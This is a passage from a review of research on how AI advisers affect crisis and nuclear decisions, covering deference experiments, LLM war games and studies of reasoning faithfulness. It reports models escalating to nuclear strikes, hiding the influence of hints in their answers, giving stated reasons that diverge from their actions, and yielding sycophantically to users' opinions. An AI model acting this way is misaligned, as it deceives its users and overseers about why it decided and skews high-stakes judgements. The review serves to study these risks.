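Holbrook and colleagues' percentages cover only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the person. Those of Kahn and colleagues appear to include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. Counting rounds the same way in both studies would bring the results closer together. *Black Box Warfare* compares trust in an AI with trust in a human. Its result is compatible with either of the others, because a person can prefer human advisers and still follow a machine's bad advice when no human is available.

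Being able to check the advice probably explains some of the remaining difference. In the aircraft task, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory of an image. But when Horowitz and Kahn hid more features and made the aircraft harder to identify, people changed their answers only three or four percentage points more often. The difficulty of checking doesn't seem to account for a gap as large as that between 18 and 67 percent.

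People's confidence in their own answers may matter more. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been 66 percent confident on average, compared with 49 percent for those who changed it. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who had got them all right. Cohen and colleagues found the same tendency with visual puzzles.

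Feedback could influence this confidence. The practice rounds in the aircraft task showed people how good they were, which gave the skilled ones a reason to trust themselves. Holbrook and colleagues gave their participants no feedback. But participants in neither study learned how often the adviser was right, so they couldn't adjust their trust in it as they went along. A cabinet facing a rare kind of crisis would have the same difficulty.

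Military training might explain the difference, since both groups of cadets resisted wrong advice and the Israeli personnel were wary of the AI. But only the West Point study compared military people with civilians, and its cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides training. A warning that the AI can be wrong doesn't explain the difference, because both the Australian cadets and the people who deferred to the robot received one.

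The Israeli results suggest that high stakes could also make people more reluctant to follow a machine. Holbrook and colleagues' participants deferred to the robot despite the threat of killing children, but they changed an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" less readily than the reverse, perhaps because of that threat. They could be cautious by not firing. In the prime minister's crisis, either choice could lead to deaths, so wanting to avoid deaths would not help her decide whether to follow the AI.

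## Experiments and exercises on what an adversary will do in a crisis

In a few experiments and exercises, people have had to judge what an adversary would do next in a crisis where both acting and waiting could be disastrous. These resemble the prime minister's position more closely than the research on exam questions, forecasts or targets does. But only one of the crisis studies, an undergraduate thesis with 113 participants, measured how an AI's assessment of an adversary changed people's decisions.

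### A false alarm in a simulated nuclear crisis

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He later said one reason was that the system showed only a handful of missiles, whereas he expected a real American first strike to be massive. The system did not explain what the Americans were thinking, so he had to work out for himself what an attack would look like.

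*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of the thesis on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), describes a survey experiment that put people in a similar position. Participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. Some indicators were reassuring, such as "no abnormalities", and others alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean North Korea was switching to secure channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

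One group saw only the 25 indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment. They believed it came from a language model that was trained on military and nuclear material and used the same indicators, but Tao had manipulated the assessments.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched the outcome all four times. For another, the AI failed once, giving an unreasonably high risk in a crisis that was not dangerous. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The table shows how many people then launched one:

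| | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 8.8 percent |
| **AI with a reliable record** | 31.4 percent |
| **AI that had failed once** | 9.1 percent |

People with the reliable AI also gave higher estimates of the danger than people without it, so the AI's assessment changed their beliefs as well as their choices.

These percentages are consistent with 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people launching. The difference between the reliable-AI and no-AI groups was statistically significant, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

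### Why some people followed the AI

Participants had about four seconds for each indicator, so they had good reason to want help. They also had reason to put some trust in an AI that had been right four times out of four. Someone with no initial view of its reliability should give its next assessment about an 83 percent chance of being right. But if the AI had agreed with the indicators in all four crises, participants could not tell from its record which to believe when the two disagreed.

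Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of a North Korean attack above about 61 percent. The AI's figure of 67 percent was just over that threshold. Someone who would have estimated 20 percent from the indicators alone would have to give the AI's figure 87 percent of the weight when averaging the two to reach 61 percent. People who launched had therefore either almost abandoned their own judgement or followed the recommendation without thinking much about the probability.

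Tao's experiment can't separate the effects of the probability, the text and the recommendation to strike, because people with the AI received all three and people without it received none. The probability alone, "67 percent", might have had the same effect, or the recommendation might have caused most of it. Tao also notes that no group received the same assessment from a human analyst. If people would have deferred just as much to a human, the result is about advice in general rather than AI.

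The participants were not much like the people who would face this decision. Their average age was 27, 68 percent reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 7 percent reported expertise in nuclear security. The main result also depends on a single test crisis, and differently worded indicators might have produced a different launch rate.

Tao suggests that the effect could be smaller in a real crisis, because leaders might read the evidence more carefully when millions of lives depend on it and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because leaders would be tired and under stress, a real system might draw on thousands of indicators that nobody could read, and leaders might have relied on the system for years. A system's record from times when there was no crisis, like a good average forecasting score, is little help in deciding whether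 to believe its first alarm.

### What one earlier failure taught people

A single earlier AI failure lowered the launch rate to about that of people who had no AI. Tao suggests that operators of nuclear warning systems should practise with simulated AI failures, but calls the evidence for this tentative.

By the same reasoning as before, one failure in four should lower a person's estimate of the AI's reliability only from 83 to 67 percent, but the launch rate fell by more than two-thirds. The larger drop may have been sensible, because the earlier failure was a false alarm in a low-risk crisis and the fifth crisis looked similar. If the AI had instead missed a real attack, people might have been more willing to launch.

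Tao writes that people who had seen the failure seemed to examine the AI's output more critically, but they may just have ignored it. Finding out would have required another crisis in which the AI's alarm was justified and the indicators were misleadingly calm. If people had dismissed that alarm too, the training would have prevented a needless strike but also led them to miss a real attack. Bo and colleagues' warnings had a similar drawback, since people who saw them mostly relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

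It is also unclear whether seeing a model get a risk score wrong would make people more cautious about its persuasive account of a rival's thinking. A minister who remembers the bad score may still find it hard to disregard a convincing explanation of why the neighbouring country's president needs a war.

### When the AI belongs to the adversary

Security professionals became more hesitant when they believed an AI was directing the attack against them. *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports a simulation of foreign interference in an election. Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where Whyte works, says almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part, although the paper's abstract mentions only the United States. One group was told that human hackers were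 responsible, another that the hackers had some help from AI, and a third that a "strategic" AI program was running the whole operation.

People who faced hackers, with or without AI help, generally did what they had been trained to do. Those who faced the AI program doubted their training, held back and asked for more intelligence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an AI explanation made people less interested in asking for more. The two results are compatible because people may want more information when an unfamiliar machine is causing the problem, but less when a machine offers to explain it.

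According to the school, experience and education influenced how professionals responded to AI-assisted hackers but made no difference when an AI program was in charge. A small group who believed that AI could one day replace their profession entirely behaved in the opposite way to everyone else. They took risks and acted against their training when they faced the AI program. Whyte found that education also did less to make them prudent. They came to the study with their belief about AI, so something else about them, such as a general taste for risk, could explain their behaviour.

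*Bolts from the blue*, Whyte's article in *International Relations*, describes two large simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had AI as a decision-support tool, and some faced a crisis in which AI had the authority to make decisions. The VCU Wilder School reports that participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When AI was a tool, their behaviour looked much more like ordinary crisis decision-making.

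An AI tool may have changed people's judgement even if they behave as usual. A cabinet could read a page written by an AI, argue about it and vote in its usual way, even if the page had changed every minister's mind.

Whyte argues that getting used to a technology won't alone remove the hesitation, because people are unsure what a new system can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. Tao's participants became more cautious after learning something specific about one system's accuracy, which relates only to the doubt about what a system can do.

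*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, found no sign that knowing more about a rival's AI changes how experienced people respond to a crisis. The 29 participants in its two exercises in 2023 had each worked in national security for at least ten years. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and gave only one group intelligence on how far Purple State used AI in its military and government. In the opening round, both groups combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves in much the same way.

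With about 15 people in each group, the exercises would probably have missed a difference of 30 percentage points. The discussions differed somewhat. Players who knew nothing about Purple State's AI wanted more diplomatic contact to reduce the uncertainty, while those who knew about it worried that its warning systems would misread the extra surveillance they wanted, the kind of mutual fear that Schelling described. CSIS concludes that the danger lies less in AI itself than in how people interact with it during a crisis. That may well be right, but the exercises did not test it, because the players had no AI adviser.

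### What senior officers say they would trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future American generals and admirals study. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used in a large war against an equally strong adversary. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and regulation, and the number of civilians killed. Officers rated their trust in each technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

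Average trust was 0.70 when the technology had maximum precision and 0.59 when its precision was moderate. It was 0.68 when a human shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. International regulation also increased trust. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when they were highest. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

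Lushenko presents this as evidence about trust in AI during strategic deliberations, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the survey asked the officers to imagine an army using a new technology in a war that had already begun, and features such as the technology's platform and civilian death toll suit a weapon better than an adviser. Lushenko argues that officers probably judge AI similarly at every level of war, and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

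None of the nine features was an explanation, so the survey can't show whether giving reasons would have increased the officers' trust. It does suggest that they would want to know how accurate a system is. Tests can measure the accuracy of a targeting system, but nobody has enough past cases to calculate it for a model that assesses a president's intentions. An officer would have to judge such a model by other signs, such as how well it writes.

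The officers also said what they would trust, but they didn't have to act on it. Lushenko accepts that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Tao's experiment has weaknesses, but it recorded what people chose under time pressure.

### A tool that finds evidence

An AI can also help people judge another government's conduct without offering any account of its thinking. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 people from a German master's course in intelligence and security studies. The participants had half an hour to brief an imaginary commander on the 2017 poison-gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles, about a third of them directly useful.

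In the articles, Western governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that an ordinary bomb had hit a rebel gas store. The researchers randomly gave some participants a tool that summarised the articles, answered questions with references to them, and highlighted names, places and dates. The others had an ordinary keyword search. Participants then rated how likely various statements were to be true and, separately, how confident they were in their judgements given the quality of the sources.

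People with the AI search tool produced better assessments and gave probabilities closer to experts', but they were no more confident. On the visual puzzles in Cohen and colleagues' study, however, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. One plausible reason for the difference is that the search tool led people to evidence they could read for themselves and didn't argue for a conclusion.

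The experiment was small, concerned an event that had already happened, and measured agreement with experts rather than accuracy. Nitzl and colleagues note that such tools are limited when information is ambiguous or contradictory, as most evidence about an adversary's plans is. With a search tool, the prime minister's staff could quickly find every report that mentions field hospitals, but they would still have to decide what the hospitals meant.

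### Two exercises on Taiwan

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, in which China blockaded Taiwan. The participants were technology and regional experts, though a later account calls them leaders. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

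The experts immediately wanted to know more about the AI system and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down, because it produces more material for people to check and becomes "just another voice in the process".

This is encouraging, but the assistant was hypothetical, which made it easier to question because the experts had no fluent explanation in front of them. If a real system had answered their questions with a convincing account of China's plans, they might have lost interest in asking more, as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

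Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that an analyst might hesitate to contradict an AI, especially when time is short. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think an AI could keep a group from agreeing too quickly by raising options nobody has considered. The exercise had no comparison group without the assistant, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

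The experts had the most trouble judging intentions when they learned that China had built an AI deep into its decision-making and removed the human from the process. They could no longer tell whether a move came from a person or a machine. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect people would usually treat an aggressive move by such a system as deliberate, even though it could be a malfunction. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. An AI explanation that gave a clear motive for every Chinese move would also encourage people to mistake malfunctions for deliberate acts.

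*Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (National Security Institute, 2024) reports a game at George Mason University in which an AI council's recommendations were consistently more defensive than those of a human security council. The human council was willing to threaten force and used offensive cyber operations against China. So AI advisers may not usually push towards war, despite Tao's experiment and Carnegie's concerns about escalation. Ministers who deferred to an adviser like this one might do too little to deter an attack. But the game compared two separate councils, so it can't show how far the humans would have changed course after reading the AI's advice.

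### ChatGPT as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a later game run by the same institute, in November 2025, in which fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0 playing Russia. People made the decisions on one side, whereas in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) models played the leaders of both.

The game began when a Russian drilling platform and its naval escort anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. NATO had to decide whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. On each turn, players had thirty minutes to agree on a response. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT, playing Russia, sent armed coastguard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding and started undersea operations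 that Russia could deny. Some players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared that NATO would look like the aggressor.

The players complained that they couldn't interpret Russia's intent, and Wolfe reports that this made it harder to plan a response. The organisers had asked ChatGPT for a two- or three-sentence rationale for each move, but it tended to describe what the move achieved instead of explaining why Russia had chosen it over the alternatives.

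A real Russian government wouldn't explain itself to NATO either, so some of this frustration was realistic. But ChatGPT may not have had a plan for the players to discover. Wolfe notes that it was consistent from turn to turn but didn't always seem to be working towards a particular outcome. At one point it proposed an Arctic environmental conference with no obvious connection to any Russian goal. Players who tried to explain that proposal could have read a clever motive into something that ChatGPT had included only for completeness.

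Wolfe wants future versions to record which alternatives the AI considered and why it rejected them. This could help organisers find mistakes, but it could also make the AI's portrayal of Russia more convincing without making it more accurate. Experts on Russia who reviewed the game thought ChatGPT was too logical and measured. For example, it never made a direct nuclear threat, partly because the organisers' instructions penalised escalation. Officials who rehearsed against it might come to expect Russia to be more cautious than it would be in a real crisis.

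As in the experiments on right and wrong answers, people could catch factual mistakes. ChatGPT justified a "scientific safety zone" around the platform by citing a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. ChatGPT also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. Both errors got through even though a gamemaster had checked each move for obvious errors before the players saw it.

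This single game shows that experienced officers facing an AI opponent can disagree about how to respond and feel unable to read its intentions. It doesn't show how often this would happen, and the reaction could be as rare as one game in twenty. The fifteen players don't count as fifteen independent results, because they heard the same arguments and responded to the same moves. No second group faced a Russia played by people, so the difficulty of reading its intentions might have had nothing to do with AI.

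### The experiment that nobody has run

No known experiment has given all participants the same AI prediction about an adversary and varied only the account of the adversary's reasoning, so the effect of such accounts on judgements of an adversary's intentions is untested. Tao showed that an AI assessment can change decisions about a rival, but did not show whether reasons contributed to the change. Marusich and colleagues separated reasons from predictions, but their profiles described students and wage earners rather than adversaries.

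Tao's crises could be adapted to test the effect of explanations. Everyone in the final crisis would see the 67 percent, without a recommendation. One group would see nothing else. A second would also read which indicators had most influenced the model. A third would instead read an account of what the North Korean leader wanted and feared, and why this pointed to an attack. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether an account of the adversary's motives has an effect beyond that of extra text. A fourth group could read the same account under a human analyst's name.

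The researchers would also need to include some crises in which the AI was wrong, for the same reason as in the targeting experiments. They should ask each person for a probability and a confidence rating separately. They should also let people wait for another report before choosing, because an account might change only their willingness to wait.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Tao's. It would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in launches from 31 to 41 percent. Researchers can recruit that many members of the public online. Experienced officials are much harder to find, and CSIS's exercises had 29.

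Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a correct judgement. In an invented crisis they choose both the outcome and the signs that come before it, so a participant who does well has only matched the researchers' idea of how a hostile state behaves. Disguised historical crises would supply real evidence, but historians still disagree about what many of those governments intended. Wolfe suggests giving an AI opponent a fixed objective that only the gamemaster can see. Researchers could then compare the players' assessments with that objective, but they would be measuring how well people read a machine's plans rather than a government's.

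## How sound the models' own accounts of adversaries are

If a model's account of an adversary is accurate, the prime minister may do better to follow it than to trust her own judgement. Such accounts are hard to check because a real government's plans are usually secret. In simulations where models play both leaders, however, researchers can compare each model's prediction with what its rival did next. The rivals in these simulations are models rather than governments, but the games still show some of the ways a model's account can be wrong.

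### Predicting the rival's next move

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and its rival, predicted the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

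The models chose from 30 moves, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each move a number that the models couldn't see: 0 for sending all forces back to where they started, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The table compares the predictions with the rival's actual moves:

| | Average error, in points | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
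|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85 | 66 percent | 6 percent |
| **GPT-5.2** | 97 | 59 percent | 11 percent |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 149 | 51 percent | 8 percent |

The middle column is a lenient test of Payne's claim that the models are generally accurate. Large military exercises score 40 on this scale and a full-scale assault scores 80, so a model that predicted an exercise when its rival was about to invade would count as within 50 points. The prime minister needs to be able to tell exactly these two cases apart. Payne has published the full results, so someone could rescore the predictions move by move.

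The last column amounts to roughly 57 severe underestimates, or nearly three per game. Some were unavoidable, because the simulation sometimes randomly replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one. Others were misreadings. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier, unfulfilled nuclear threat suggested its resolve was cracking. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won the game.

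Sometimes a model's reasoning was better than its prediction. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and a random accident turned it into nuclear war. The accident makes Gemini's prediction look worse than it was, but a reader who had looked only at the prediction would have missed that Gemini had raised the possibility of a real strike.

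GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated them by 55. An adviser's choice of model could therefore bias the assessment before anyone has read the evidence. It is unclear how well these figures would apply to human leaders, since models trained on much the same text may predict each other more accurately than they would predict a president.

### Where the escalation comes from

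At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were accidents that followed less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession, even when losing.

If models predict that real governments will behave like this, they will predict too many attacks, as Johnson supposes in the argument about "synthetic foresight". But the rules of the game also encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Several scenarios described restraint as ruinous, and in one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline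 and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a rough test of the rules. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was then told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game assigns rather than from the models' dispositions.

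Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. Setting the two studies side by side shows what is missing:

| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a list |
|---|---|---|
| **No assigned goal** | No war (League and Dawson) | Neither study tried this |
| **Assigned goal** | Nuclear weapons used (League and Dawson) | Nuclear weapons used in 95 percent of games (Payne) |

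League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. Payne's results already suggest goals aren't the whole explanation. In the same scenario about keeping allies loyal, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

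The dependence on goals is a problem for assessing intentions, however small it is. The prime minister wants to know what the neighbour's president wants. If her adviser asks a model to play a president "who wants the border towns back", the adviser has already assumed an answer to her question, and an attack in the simulation is no evidence that the real president wants to attack.

Smaller changes matter too. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a war game in which Mistral-7B, a small model, played eight countries. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation first cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Lowering the setting that controls how random the model's text is cut it by up to 48 percent. They present this as good news for governments that want restrained advice, but it is a problem for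 anyone using the model to predict an adversary, because these changes affect the model's behaviour and not the adversary's.

Wolfe's NATO game, in which ChatGPT played Russia, shows the same dependence. Its instructions penalised escalation, whereas Payne's scenarios punished restraint, and they produced a Russia that experts thought too measured. Some of the officers also felt that Russia's pressure would have come whatever NATO did. The prime minister couldn't use a model with that fault to predict how the neighbour would respond if she called up the reserves.

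### Comparisons with people

Another way to judge the models is to compare their choices with those of people facing the same crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a game in which they advised an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, meaning that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

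All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically. Lamparth and colleagues describe the discussions the models wrote between team members as having a "farcical harmony".

More important for judging intentions, describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A model like that can't predict how a reckless president would behave differently from a cautious one, though it could easily write an explanation of the difference. The newer models Payne tested may have a milder form of the same weakness. One of the two leaders in the games was cautious and the other a risk-taker, but Payne found that each model kept its own style of play whichever leader it was given.

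The experts were playing their own side, so agreement with them shows that a model can imitate American advisers, which is a different skill from predicting what China would do.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, come a little closer, because their participants played several countries, including China and Russia. They compared six models with groups of American students in four simulations, on the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and a wildfire. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

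The researchers attribute the fall to models updating their strategies differently from people, but it may have a simpler cause. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas each model, under the published prompt, had to answer for both rounds in a single reply. The models may therefore never have learned what the students had done.

Each model also had to explain its choices. The most common main reason, given in 34 to 38 percent of explanations, was "strategic stability and de-escalation", and Solopova and colleagues describe the reasoning of all six models as cooperative. Yet all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

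The paper can't establish that the models' stated reasons conflicted with their actions, although they appear to. GPT-4o sorted the reasons into categories, and its instructions put deterrence, signalling to adversaries and the balance of power under "stability and de-escalation". Justifying sending warships as a way to deter China would therefore have counted as "stability and de-escalation". The paper also doesn't report which reasons went with which actions, and the students' choices became more severe as well.

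Still, readers should be careful with this vocabulary, because frightened and greedy governments can both describe a troop build-up as a contribution to stability.

Of the models in these studies, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, and the Gemini 3 models also have successors. Over that time, AI systems have come to do much better in forecasting tournaments, so the newest models may also be better at predicting what rivals will do. But the trend in Lamparth and colleagues' study ran the other way, with the oldest model closest to the experts.

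### The same crisis, a different answer

A cabinet usually sees the answer from only one run of a model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend how far a named country should escalate in various crises, asking each question five times. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25 percent.

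Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for some of the disagreement. They also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might be just as inconsistent. The models were advising a state rather than predicting its behaviour. Still, a minister who reads a confidently worded recommendation to make a nuclear threat cannot tell whether the next run would have advised against it.

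The language a model reasons in can change both its decision and the reasons it gives. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In English it tended to write about removing uncertainty, and in Japanese about the moral harm of killing millions of people. Five of the nine models recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

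A reader would conclude from the Japanese answers alone that the model had firm moral objections to a first strike, but might conclude from the English answers alone that it had few.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model can give sensible reasons for a correct prediction even if those reasons didn't lead it to the prediction. To test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers often ask it a question, then ask again with a note that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the note influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's text mentions the note.

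In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints to study reasoning models and found that the models failed to acknowledge the hints' influence even in their reasoning traces, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the trace separately from the answer that users see, in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model whose weights are public. The trace mentioned the hint but the answer didn't in 55.4 percent of cases, and neither mentioned it in another 11.8 percent. A person who read only the answer would therefore have seen no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

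For gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, *Lie to Me* reports the figures as 93 percent of traces and 0 percent of answers. A user who gets only a summary of the trace may not see the revealing sentence.

These percentages depend a good deal on how researchers count faithful cases. A model can mention a hint in its trace without having relied on it, and may leave it out of a short answer for brevity. In *Lie to Me*, 69.7 percent of cases counted as faithful under one scoring method and 82.6 percent under another.

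*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models can act on one line of reasoning and then offer a different, more acceptable explanation. The study used extreme hints, including expressions of hatred towards humans, so models may do this less often with ordinary requests.

There is also evidence that explanations often carry real information about the model that wrote them, though not necessarily about the adversary. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than models that don't reason before answering. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model tried to predict how the first would answer a slightly changed question. For every model evaluated, the predictions were better when the second model had read the first model's explanation.

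Payne's design partly addresses this, because each model wrote its assessment before choosing a move and so couldn't invent it afterwards to fit the move. But a model could still ignore what it had written. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 repeatedly noted that its position was getting worse but continued to show the same restraint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which a trace is faithful only if the information that decides the answer passes through the written reasoning, rather than going straight from the question to the answer. Researchers can check this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Touchent did something similar by telling Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese about an English prompt. Launches fell from 93 percent with English reasoning to 37 percent, so the reasoning probably affected the decision. But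 the instruction itself could have been responsible, because telling the model to reason in English had raised launches from 40 percent to 93 percent.

### Agreement with the user

The adviser's own opinion can act as a hint. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with what its user believes at the expense of the truth. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could reliably answer correctly, and found that a user's wrong opinion could still change the models' answers, more often when the user repeated it over several rounds. In *SWAY* (2026), six models agreed more readily the more firmly the user stated a view, and views phrased as commands had the strongest effect.

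*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more considerations in favour of the user's position than against it, and that this imbalance has neither grown nor shrunk significantly since 2024.

Sycophancy makes a model's agreement nearly worthless as evidence. In the earlier example, the model wrote "they will attack" in 90 percent of hostile cases and 60 percent of harmless ones, which justified raising the prime minister's belief from 0.20 to 0.27. Suppose that when the adviser first says "I'm sure they're coming", those rates rise to 98 and 90 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.1, and her belief should rise only to 0.21. Disagreement would be stronger evidence. The model would disagree with the adviser in 2 percent of hostile cases and 10 percent of harmless ones, so her belief should fall to about 0.05 if it did.

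This may help explain why the people in Ming's forecasting pilot who used an AI to check a guess did so badly. Agreement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) allows for this by first marking whether each of the user's claims deserves correction. Nobody can do that for a minister's hunch about a president the way researchers can for a factual claim.

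### Why readers can't see these faults on the page

When a model's explanation omits something that influenced its estimate, the text doesn't reveal the omission. If the model arrived at 70 percent because the adviser was certain, its explanation will still cite the election and the field hospitals. Both may be real, so the staff could check every fact in the explanation and find nothing wrong.

Readers' impressions don't help much either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased. *Lie to Me* found that models were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked through social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. Its two scoring methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to the user's opinion, so this influence is hard to detect even for researchers who can read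 the full trace.

The staff can learn more by changing the question than by rereading the answer. They could take the election out of the cables and ask again. If the model still gives 70 percent, the election probably had little effect on its estimate, even if the explanation presents it as important. They could also have someone ask without giving an opinion, or while giving the opposite opinion. Each version needs several runs because the answer may change by chance, but a run takes minutes, so there is time before the cabinet meets at six. Ministers shouldn't rely on any one account if the accounts disagree, and even if they all agree, the model may be making the same mistake about the president every time.

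## Reports from military and intelligence use

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Unlike the experiments and simulations, this case involved real officials, a real rival and a risk of war.

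### The Chinese ship

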